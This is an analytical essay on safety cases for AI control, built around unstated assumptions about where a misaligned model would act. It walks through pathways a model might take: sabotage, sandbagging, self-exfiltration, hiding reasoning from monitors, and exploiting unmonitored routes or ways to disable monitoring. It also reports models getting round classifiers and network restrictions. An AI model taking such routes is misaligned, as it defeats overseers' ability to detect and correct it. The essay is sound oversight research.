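# Assumptions about where an adversary will act in AI control and AI safety cases

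## How safety arguments for AI systems come to include an adversary

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written such cases for decades, mostly about equipment that wears out and people who make mistakes. AI developers have begun to write similar arguments about language models working as agents, which run commands and edit files for hours at a time. But such a model might take harmful actions that nobody asked for and then conceal them. The argument therefore has to hold against an adversary, which may be a misaligned model or a human attacker.

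An argument of that kind needs a premise about where the adversary would act, whether or not its writers state one. The field has no settled name for this premise, but a working label is "attention assumption", an assumption about which pathways an adversary will notice, try or prefer. A pathway is a route through particular systems by which an adversary's action could lead to harm.

### Misalignment and control

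A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend and would object to. Much of the public evidence of misalignment comes from simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed frontier models (the most capable of their day) in high-stakes scenarios as autonomous agents, and found them covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later events. The scenarios were artificial, so the results give little idea of how often models would do such things in ordinary use, but they make it hard for a developer to dismiss the possibility.

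AI control consists of measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned. The developer assumes, for the sake of argument, that the model is hostile, and asks what would prevent it from causing harm. Some measures restrict the model, for example by denying it access to certain files or requiring a person to approve certain commands. Many others involve monitoring, in which people or software check records of what the model did and wrote for signs of trouble, either as it works or afterwards. Someone also has to respond to those signs in time to prevent harm.

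Developers run control evaluations to test whether such measures work. A red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, plays the part of the misaligned system, and evaluators count how often it does harm before anyone stops it. Before the evaluation, someone writes a threat model that describes the adversary, its access, its capabilities and the harm that could follow. The threat model largely determines what the red team attacks. The red team will probably never try a route that the threat model omits, and the final score will then be the same as if that route did not exist.

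### What a safety case looks like

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its payment software. The main claim of its safety case is that the agent will not get harmful code into the live system. Two smaller claims support it. The first is that the agent's code can reach the live system only through a review gate, and the second is that the gate stops at least nine in ten harmful changes. The evidence for the first claim is the permission settings on the code repository. The evidence for the second is a control evaluation in which a red team submitted 200 harmful changes and the reviewers stopped 190. The argument connects this evidence to the main claim by reasoning that the agent's code has only one route to the live system, the gate stops most harmful changes, and the bank will switch the agent off the first time the gate catches one.

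Anyone checking this case would look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false or unsupported. Suppose a script copies settings from a test server to the live system every night, and the agent can write to the test server. The agent then has two ways to reach the live system. The review figures are still accurate, but they no longer support the main claim.

### Three arguments for safety

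Developers can make three broad arguments that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe. The capability argument is that the model is unable to do the harm. The alignment argument is that the model does not intend to do it. The control argument is that if the model tried, people or safeguards would notice and stop it in time.

The original hope was to make all three arguments separately. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand, so no single argument would have to be very good.

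The control argument introduces an adversary because it assumes, at least provisionally, that the model has both the ability and the intent to do serious harm. Where a model would attempt harm doesn't matter if it cannot do serious harm anywhere or has no harmful intent. Once both are assumed, a great deal depends on what the model would do.

### The 2025 sabotage risk report

Anthropic (2025) applied these ideas to its own model Claude Opus 4 in its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report. The report defines sabotage as misaligned autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. It excludes cases where people who mean harm play the central part, so the model is the only adversary considered. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It declined to give a number because its staff did not understand the pathways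 to such outcomes well enough to agree on one.

Anthropic's policy will require an "affirmative case" about misalignment once its models pass a certain capability threshold, and the pilot report was practice for that. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a summary published alongside the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below some level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the risk as they found it. The report still serves the same purpose as a safety case, and its first-named author has loosely called it one.

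In a November 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman explained why the plan of three separate arguments, based on capability, alignment and control, did not work for current models. The capability argument had become dubious for simple kinds of sabotage, because models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" with nobody watching. The alignment argument almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no latent malign intentions, but Anthropic could not rule out a rare lapse, in which something in the context knocks a model out of its usual character for one session, and that session happens to offer a chance to do damage. Bowman thought developers knew what a convincing control argument would involve, but neither Anthropic nor any other frontier developer had all the infrastructure for it, and the trade-offs with privacy and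 response time were still rough.

The team started from the harm and worked backward. They listed nine pathways to it, assembled a few dozen small claims about the model and the company's safeguards, and wrote a couple of pages on each pathway explaining how the claims together made it unlikely. They spent most of the six months finding out who would notice if the model did a particular odd thing, whom those people would tell, and how fast anyone would act. This meant talking to hundreds of people, and it turned up surprises, including a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking.

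The argument relied heavily on three of the claims, all about Opus 4 itself. The first was that it was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous action. The second was that on complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions. Evidence for the second claim included SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an innocent main task and a harmful side task, and asks it to finish the side task without a monitor catching it. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic added that it was not highly confident its testers had drawn out the model's best performance.

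Anthropic rated two sources of reassurance for each of the nine pathways below: the model's lack of any inclination to take the pathway, and monitoring with related safeguards.

| Pathway | Misaligned actions needed | Lack of inclination | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across much safety research ("diffuse sandbagging") | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of particular safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
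| Hidden weaknesses in code, for later misaligned models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of future models | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking the developer's confidential information | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying its own weights out and running independently ("self-exfiltration") | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong |
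| Running an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company for a sustained period | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other large AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions within major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

Monitoring is rated "strong" on only one of nine pathways, and that rating depends partly on claims about the model's capability. Anthropic expected to catch a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) because the task is complicated. It expected that Opus 4 would probably reveal the attempt in its written reasoning, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. A more capable model would weaken this argument even if the monitoring stayed the same, so the calculation that multiplies three one-in-ten chances does not apply here. Anthropic acknowledged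 that a substantial change in its findings on capabilities, alignment or safeguards could raise the risk substantially.

The number of actions needed also matters. A model that has to misbehave hundreds of times gives its overseers hundreds of chances to catch it, and Anthropic thought a handful of unambiguous detections could be enough to make it withdraw the model from key uses or monitor it far more closely. A leak takes only one simple action, and Anthropic judged leaks the pathway it was least able to rule out, though also the furthest removed from catastrophe.

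Two teams reviewed the work, one inside Anthropic and one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other internal material. Both teams accepted the overall risk level but doubted some of the argument and evidence. METR's questions also exposed a misunderstanding within Anthropic about how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters a good deal because that reasoning is one of the main things the monitors read.

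Anthropic called the nine pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. It argued that the same evidence and considerations would largely rule out any other severe pathway, not that the list was complete. This is fairly plausible for evidence about the model, since a model that cannot keep a secret on one complex task will probably struggle to do so on another. It is less plausible for evidence about monitoring, because a monitor on the code repository does not detect what happens elsewhere.

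### What changed in the later reports

Anthropic has revised the format several times since. In February 2026 it issued a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which covered eight pathways and no longer included the leak pathway. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of that report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for the same month assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally, and treated sabotage as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. Anthropic expected to publish a new edition every three to six months.

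Meanwhile, the capability argument was weakening. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about the considerably more capable Claude Mythos Preview, replaced the older structure with the questions of whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed. Anthropic conceded that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in its pathways, and that limits on access could not by themselves rule out any of them. It had not released the model for general use, so it set aside the two pathways that ran through other organisations and considered only the other six. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August Anthropic was acknowledging that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer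 capture increases in models' capabilities".

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is the most formal version so far. It sets out eight numbered claims, beginning with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and goes back to eight pathways. It also defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation in a given context, so the adversary need not be a model with a lasting plan. It can be one bad session. Anthropic divides the risk it covers among three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown but pervasive, and unknown but confined to certain contexts. In symbols, the covered risk is

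$$R = \sum_{k} P_k \, H_k \, U_k$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ occurs, $H_k$ is the harm to expect if it does, and $U_k$ is the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic put the overall risk at "low", up from "very low", and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The outside check was thinner than in 2025. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their METR review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

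The formula covers only harm that arrives through the listed pathways, so the argument relies on Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", to address harm by any other route. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thought the list useful but rejected that claim. If a developer prepares for eight dangers it has named, its success against them is weak evidence about a ninth. The objection is a good one, and it applies most strongly to $U_k$, the term that depends on where the safeguards are.

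By the bank's figures, if the agent makes every attempt through the review gate, 5 percent of its harmful changes reach the live system. If it instead makes one attempt in ten through the test server, where nobody is looking and every attempt works, 14.5 percent reach the live system, nearly three times as many. The control evaluation's result is still 190 out of 200. The control argument holds only for the places where its writers expect the adversary to act, and the bank's measurements don't show how the agent would divide its attempts.

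## What makes an assumption load-bearing, vulnerable or hidden

The bank's safety case relies on the agent making nearly all its attempts through the review gate, but nobody has written this assumption down. Military planners have long had the same trouble with unwritten assumptions. Around 1990, staff at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed a method for finding them while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method and defines its terms.

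### Three properties

They define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. They deliberately left truth out of the definition. The number in "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" comes from indirect measurement, so the statement is a judgement that could be wrong, even though it looks like a fact. They thought the judgements most likely to cause an organisation serious disruption were those it had come to treat as facts.

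An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar replaced the 1993 term "important" with "load-bearing" in *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. Without a horizon, almost any assumption would count as vulnerable, because it could eventually fail. For a safety case, the horizon is the period the argument covers.

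An assumption is hidden, or "implicit" in Dewar's terms, if the plan depends on it but doesn't state it. The planners may never have noticed it, or they may have left it out deliberately, as Army planners did with the assumption that the United States would still have a separate Army in 15 years. A stated assumption can also become hidden over time. Dewar described organisations that carry out a plan successfully and then forget why it worked, until the original assumptions are just part of how things are done and nobody may question them.

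Dewar and colleagues listed "The enemy cannot possibly approach by that route" among the hidden assumptions that had turned out to be deadly. This is an attention assumption, or close to one.

### The negation test

We can test whether an assumption is load-bearing by supposing it is false, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations. Dewar and colleagues did not count this assumption as load-bearing, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to fight that way, because its operations would stay the same if it fought alone on some occasion. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they weren't, the whole concept would be in serious trouble.

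For the bank, the test can be numerical. Let $x$ be the share of harmful attempts that the agent makes through the test server, where every attempt works. The gate misses 5 percent of the rest, so the share of all attempts that reach the live system is

$$0.05\,(1-x) + x = 0.05 + 0.95x$$

If the bank wants to stop nine in ten harmful changes across the whole system, $x$ can be at most about 0.053, or one attempt in nineteen. The safety case still holds if the agent uses the test server once in a hundred attempts, but not if it does so once in ten. The assumption is false in both cases, so it helps to ask how false it would have to be to change the conclusion.

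### The five steps

The negation test belongs to the first of five steps in Dewar's method:

1. Identify the load-bearing assumptions, including the hidden ones.
2. Work out which of them are vulnerable, and to what.
3. Choose signposts, events that would show an assumption starting to fail.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure anyway.

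If you rely on an unreliable car to get to dinner, repairing it is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. The bank could shape its assumption by removing the agent's access to the test server, and hedge by making sure it can quickly restore the live system to yesterday's settings.

In the Army exercise, the researchers read the planning documents, interviewed the people who wrote them, and identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. For the second step, they asked 16 experts to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's missions. The researchers used the questions to infer what the experts thought might have changed, then matched those changes against the assumptions. They concluded that the first step needs people who know the organisation well, but that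 outsiders may be better at the second.

There is little evidence that this planning method works. Dewar and colleagues admitted that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method effective, and proposed to judge theirs by whether planners found it useful. Dewar later reported that a typical application revealed one or two hidden assumptions that were both load-bearing and vulnerable, which often amazed the planners. This is encouraging, but Dewar invented the method, and nobody can count the surprises it prevented.

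### How the properties come apart

The three properties vary independently, as a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio shows. Most of the examples below are Dewar's.

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your guest is free on Friday (a first date) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Your guest is free on Friday (your spouse's birthday) | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Your guest likes seafood, which is all the restaurant serves | Yes | Yes | Usually |
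| The sun will rise tomorrow | Yes | No | Usually |
| It won't rain, though the restaurant has free tables indoors | No | Yes | No |

Only the seafood is likely to ruin the evening unexpectedly. You would probably have asked about Friday, and the sun isn't worth worrying about.

In practice, the load-bearing assumptions may still often be the hidden ones. Dewar and colleagues reviewed the sample of Army assumptions they had published and judged that only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing. This is probably because people plan for the failure of assumptions they have written down, so those failures do less damage. If so, a reviewer who checks only the stated assumptions of a safety case is mostly checking the ones that matter least.

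### What is not quite an assumption

A scope limit sets which cases an argument covers. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report left out cases where people who mean harm play the central part, so such a case would not make the report wrong. The scope limit in the April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview is closer to an assumption. Leaving out the two pathways through other organisations was fair while the model was not on general release, but anyone who applies the overall risk rating to a later, wider release assumes that those pathways don't matter.

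A simplification is a statement that the writers know is not strictly true but expect to cause only a small error. For example, the bank might treat its 200 test changes as equally harmful. Anthropic's list of nine "sufficiently representative" pathways is a harmless simplification if the evidence about those nine also covers the pathways left out. Otherwise it is a load-bearing assumption.

A gap in evidence is a question that the writers leave open. Anthropic admitted its doubts about whether testers had seen the full capabilities of Claude Opus 4, so readers could lower their confidence to match. Suppose the bank has no record of the agent misusing the test server, but nobody watches that server, so there would be no record either way. The bank has a gap in its evidence if it reports that it doesn't know whether the agent has misused the server. But if it cites "no misuse to date" as a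 reason for confidence, it has assumed that misuse would have left a trace.

### Defeaters and unsupported claims

Safety engineers approach the same problem by attacking the argument. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases, has precise rules for what happens to an argument when somebody doubts part of it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) gave every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on other claims is true only if all of them are true. If one is unsupported, so is the claim above it, and so on up to the top claim.

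A defeater makes the claim it attacks unsupported until someone shows the defeater is false. Even a defeater as vague as "I think there's something missing here" stops the case from being complete, however good the rest of it is.

In the bank's case, the nightly script leaves the claim that the gate is the only route unsupported, so the main claim above is unsupported too. This means that the bank no longer has a good argument that the agent won't do harm, though the agent may still do none.

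Under these rules, a claim formally marked as an assumption needs a written justification, but it counts as true unless somebody challenges it. A hidden assumption does not appear in the diagram, so nobody can challenge it directly. The best place to attack is often what Bloomfield and colleagues call a sideclaim, a supporting claim that no other cases need considering. In their example, an electrician argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. A sceptic attacks the sideclaim by pointing out that the bulb may soon wear out.

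Writers can also accept a defeater as a residual risk if they judge it tolerable given its likelihood and impact. It then no longer blocks the top claim. Failure records may provide the likelihood for equipment, but the likelihood for an adversary depends on what the adversary chooses to do. If the bank accepts the nightly script as a residual risk because the agent probably won't use it, the bank is relying on an attention assumption to restore its top claim.

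Assurance 2.0 can also express confidence in numbers. The doubt in a claim is one minus the confidence in it, and by default the doubt in a conclusion is the sum of the doubts in its supporting claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of an argument that an AI system could not help much with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each to be 95 percent confident in its conclusion, since seven doubts of 0.7 percent add up to about 5 percent. They expected high confidence to be even harder to reach for a whole safety case. A hidden assumption is left out of the sum, so the total doubt is too low by however much doubt the assumption deserves.

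### Arguing by elimination

A safety case that uses eliminative argumentation is organized mainly around doubts. Its writers list the reasons why a system might not be safe and try to eliminate each one, rather than collecting reasons why it is safe. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 to establish scientific theories this way.

*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) sorts defeaters, or doubts about an argument, by what they attack. A rebutting defeater gives a reason a claim may be false, as in "the valve will open, unless it is stuck". An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as that the tests all passed but were run on a different system from the one in use. An undercutting defeater accepts the premises but denies that the conclusion follows. In the paper's example, settling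 every identified doubt about a claim shows that it is true, unless there is a doubt that nobody identified.

That last example applies to the method itself. Some versions record confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified, so a case that has eliminated all seven of its identified doubts gets a perfect score, even if the one that matters is an eighth that nobody identified. Diemert and colleagues acknowledged that listing doubts only shifts the question to whether the list is complete. They proposed also arguing that it is complete, for instance from the experience of the people who made it, and telling readers about any doubt that remains. This is sensible, but the case still depends on the assumption that the list is complete.

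Even doubts that people find can get lost. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers still handle these doubts, called defeaters, in an ad hoc way and document them poorly. It proposes a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, what it assumes, why somebody accepted or dismissed it, and what should prompt another look. The cards have been tried on only two systems, so their value is plausible but mostly untested. They would preserve the reasons for dismissing a doubt, which people will need when the experts who dismissed it have left and the system has changed.

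### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers, so the best opportunity to prevent the accident was lost. He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they were documenting what they already knew, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

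"Safe anyway" is an unusual assumption because it is also the safety case's conclusion. It was certainly load-bearing, but the negation test would have been hard to run, because supposing it false meant supposing that the aircraft was dangerous, and then nothing in the safety case could be taken on trust. The assumption also made every gap look harmless, since anyone who already believed the aircraft was safe could treat a missing analysis as missing paperwork.

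Barrett and colleagues have a similar worry about AI safety cases, where the developer usually wants to reach a particular conclusion. They recommend that other people, including some from outside the company, look for flaws in the argument. They suggest that these critics' biases will point the other way and cancel out the developer's. That may work when the two sides have different biases. But in the Nimrod's case, all the organisations involved shared the assumption, and critics are unlikely to attack an assumption they share.

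### Are AI safety cases repeating this?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI safety cases are at risk of becoming "paper safety", documents that only confirm what their writers already believe. In established industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system, and use it to decide how to eliminate or reduce each hazard. AI researchers have mostly written safety arguments about finished models at deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in testing. They also found a published AI safety case that gave evidence for a major claim but no argument connecting the two.

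Much of this seems right, and hidden assumptions in particular are easier to find while the designers are still making their decisions. It is less clear how much the older methods help with an adversary. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. A hazard analysis can establish how a fuel leak might start a fire without accounting for strategic choice, but an analysis of an adversary has to consider where it would choose to act.

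Haddon-Cave proposed replacing the military's safety cases with "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes as succinct, home-grown and "document-lite". According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Anthropic's risk reports differ from these. They make a more modest claim than safety cases do, but the 2025 report was still about 60 pages long.

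Bowman defended this choice in the November 2025 talk, before the York group's paper appeared in the conference proceedings. Bowman said that in other fields, "safety case" implies rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics. AI safety has nothing like that yet, so Anthropic chose a weaker term, though Bowman would like the field to reach the stronger standard. Bowman also valued the exercise as a source of plans for future safeguards, which is close to what the critics want a safety case to be.

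The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both think current AI arguments fall short of what engineers usually mean by a safety case. A modest title stops readers from expecting too much, but a risk report can depend on a hidden assumption just as easily as a safety case can, and Anthropic's first risk report did.

### The file permissions

Bowman's team found an untracked problem with Anthropic's file permissions, which determine who may read or change which files. The problem turned out to be load-bearing in two or three of the nine pathways. Bowman concluded that Anthropic should intervene, but did not identify the files or the pathways or say how long the problem had existed.

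Suppose the permissions controlled who could change a shared store of research data. The arguments about sabotage of safety research and about corrupted training data might both depend on the assumption that the model could not alter that store. The assumption could go unstated in both, because people seldom write down that permissions work. It would be vulnerable within months, because staff change permissions whenever they start a project or move files.

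If the assumption is false, both pathway arguments lose a premise and the other seven are unaffected. Under Assurance 2.0, the overall conclusion is still unsupported because it needs all nine. The team could restore it by showing that monitoring, or the model's lack of inclination, is enough without the permissions. The team could also correct the permissions and put somebody in charge of them (a shaping action), and keep a protected copy of the data (a hedge). Correcting one setting would repair both arguments, so it makes sense to look first for assumptions that several pathways share.

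By November 2025, Anthropic had been working on safety cases for misalignment for more than two years and had written detailed ones for hypothetical future models. Bowman said that working on a real deployment dramatically changed the team's focus. A hypothetical model runs on hypothetical infrastructure, so the writers have to make up the permissions.

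## What it means to assume where an adversary will act

People who write safety arguments often fail to separate the attention assumption, which is about which pathways an adversary will notice or choose, from assumptions about what it can do, what it can reach, what it wants and what it knows. The bank has to make all five kinds of assumption.

| Assumption | The bank's version | How the bank could check |
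|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can write a harmful change that looks harmless | Ask it to write some in a test |
| Access | The agent can write to the test server | Read the permission settings |
| Intent | The agent may want harmful code in the live system | Study its training and past behaviour |
| Knowledge | The agent has read about the nightly script | Search the files it has opened |
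| Attention | The agent will nearly always go through the review gate | Watch where it makes attempts, if it ever makes any |

An agent could have everything it needs to use the test server and still send every harmful change through the gate, because that is how it submits all its other work. The agent may also know that a script copies settings every night but not notice that this offers a way into the live system.

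The distinction matters because the bank's belief that the agent won't think of the test server doesn't stop the agent from writing to it. If the bank removes the agent's write access, it no longer has to care whether the agent would have thought of the server.

### Salient to whom?

Salience is how readily a target comes to mind, which depends on who is considering it. The review gate is salient to the bank's engineers because they built it, and to the red team because the engineers asked them to attack it. Neither fact is much evidence that the gate is salient to the agent, which may do most of its work on the test server.

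Anthropic's April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview was unusually open about assuming where a model's attention would go. Anthropic's automated monitoring missed some of the model's work as an agent, and a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict what it missed. There were also simple ways to disable the monitoring. When staff asked the model to guess the most important weaknesses, it didn't mention these. Anthropic concluded that the gap was "probably more similar to a fixed reduction in classifier recall" than to a vulnerability the model would exploit. Recall is the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches, so the comparison assumes that misbehaviour would fall within the unmonitored work only by chance.

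Anthropic's decision to ask the model was better than having staff guess what it would notice, since they would probably have guessed what they noticed themselves. But one answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what an agent might find after hours of work inside the system. A model that wanted to use the gap would also have a reason not to mention it. Anthropic had separate evidence that the model was bad at keeping secrets, which makes deliberate concealment less likely but doesn't show what the model might find during longer work.

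### A model that is only pursuing its task

Much of the misbehaviour that developers have seen in real use doesn't fit the word "attention", which suggests an adversary looking for a place to do harm. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. The model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own.

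Such a model can still end up on a listed pathway. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that Mythos Preview would work around a security restriction and leave a permanent vulnerability behind, or set up an unmonitored copy of itself just to avoid a permissions limit. The model would be focused mainly on the obstacle in its way. A developer trying to predict where it will do harm should therefore look at what tasks people give it and which restrictions get in the way. This makes the attention assumption easier to check than usual, because developers can see from records of ordinary work where models get stuck.

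A list of malicious pathways may be a poor guide to harm that a model causes by accident. In two incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage of Anthropic's monitoring flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on to a researcher, probably because its filters focus on the high-risk pathways.

thezvi makes a broader objection, that the August 2026 report concentrates on deliberate harm and neglects harm that a model does incidentally while pursuing its own ends. This is only partly fair. Anthropic's threat model in April explicitly included side effects of misaligned actions, and left out only honest mistakes and intentional misuse. But the pathways themselves mostly describe sabotage and escape, which are odd headings under which to look for a model that is in a hurry to finish a job.

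A commentary also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the cyber incidents behind the higher August risk rating all happened where automated monitoring sampled only 0.2 percent of activity. The models need not have sought out these sparsely monitored settings, since whoever assigned their tasks may have put them there.

### An adversary that knows the list

An adversary that has read the defender's list of pathways and knows how well each one is guarded can choose the weakest, or one that isn't on the list. This is a realistic worry for language models because public reports can end up in their training data. Anthropic withheld the details of its monitoring weaknesses from the public version of the April update for that reason. It conceded that its protections against misbehaviour relied "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", and would work somewhat less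 well if a human or an earlier model had planted detailed instructions in the training data. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that anyone capable of this would try to plant the most useful information, which is another attention assumption, this time about whoever corrupts the data.

An adversary that knows the list may still not take the weakest pathway. It may want to cause a harm that it can only reach through a well-guarded pathway, or it may distrust what it has read. thezvi raised the possibility that the simple ways to disable monitoring were traps. Still, a useful check on any safety argument is to ask whether its conclusion would hold if the adversary had the list. If it wouldn't, the argument depends on the adversary not having the list, and somebody should be responsible for keeping it secret.

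### From a test score to a claim about the adversary

A control evaluation produces a number for the red team. Developers usually get from there to the adversary by way of four premises:

1. The listed pathways are all that matter.
2. The red team tries them as the adversary would, or better.
3. The measures catch the red team at rate $r$.
4. The measures work in use as they did in the test.

The conclusion is that the measures will catch the adversary at about rate $r$. The bank has measured only one part of this argument, the rate $r$, which is 0.95. Someone who is 95 percent sure of each premise should have up to 20 percent doubt about the conclusion, according to the rule for adding doubts that Barrett and colleagues applied.

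Safety case writers make assumptions about where an adversary will act both when they list the pathways to harm and when they rely on a red team. The list depends on such an assumption if they leave out a pathway because they don't expect the adversary to take it, but not if they leave it out because it can't lead to serious harm. For the pathways that remain, they use the red team's choices as a proxy for the adversary's.

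### Whether the list is complete

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an argument that a model lacks the ability to add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. They state as a sideclaim that each breakdown is complete. They treat novel attacks separately from conventional ones because experts can list conventional attacks but may be unable to foresee novel ones. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case.

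The template also lets the developer take a shortcut by testing the easiest attacks, on the grounds that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable for capability, since attacks can be roughly ordered by difficulty, but it doesn't carry over to detection. Because the bank is watching its gate, it can catch very sophisticated changes there and miss crude ones on the test server.

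Google DeepMind tried to avoid relying on a list of pathways to harm. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing misaligned aims, because that would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests indicated that the model did not have both. If a model does need both, the argument rules out every pathway, and nobody has to guess which one the model would prefer.

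*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two cases in which people caused great damage without stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody made a change through a privileged route and the ordinary controls failed.

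CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves used as a threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show whether a misaligned model would choose such a route. But CrowdStrike is enough to challenge DeepMind's claim that severe harm is impossible without stealth. The reviewers found that DeepMind had supported this claim with little more than an analogy to the oversight of human employees.

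Another paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), calls the same gap surprising, since safety engineers normally list the hazards and pathways first and then argue about each. The RobotCorp safety case it discusses fills the gap with a breakdown by pathway and additional controls. This takes more work and again raises the question of whether the list is complete, but readers can at least see what is on it.

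The reviewers of DeepMind's case also point out that a model might weaken a developer's safety systems without causing direct harm, and a later model could then exploit the weakness. People who start their list from the final harms can easily miss this. They might include the theft of model weights but overlook the system that records who accessed them.

### What a strong red team can show

Developers can reply that the adversary's preferences don't matter if the red team is good enough. A red team with more skill, time and information than the adversary should do at least as well, so its results are an upper bound on the adversary's.

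This is true within limits. Let $S$ be the set of pathways in the red team's brief, and $d_i$ the chance of detecting an attempt on pathway $i$. A perfect red team will find the least-guarded pathway in $S$. An adversary that also stays within $S$ therefore faces a chance of detection of at least

$$\min_{i \in S} d_i$$

The red team's results provide no bound for an adversary outside $S$. Even if the bank had hired the best programmers in the country, they would have left the test server alone, because their task was to get changes past the gate.

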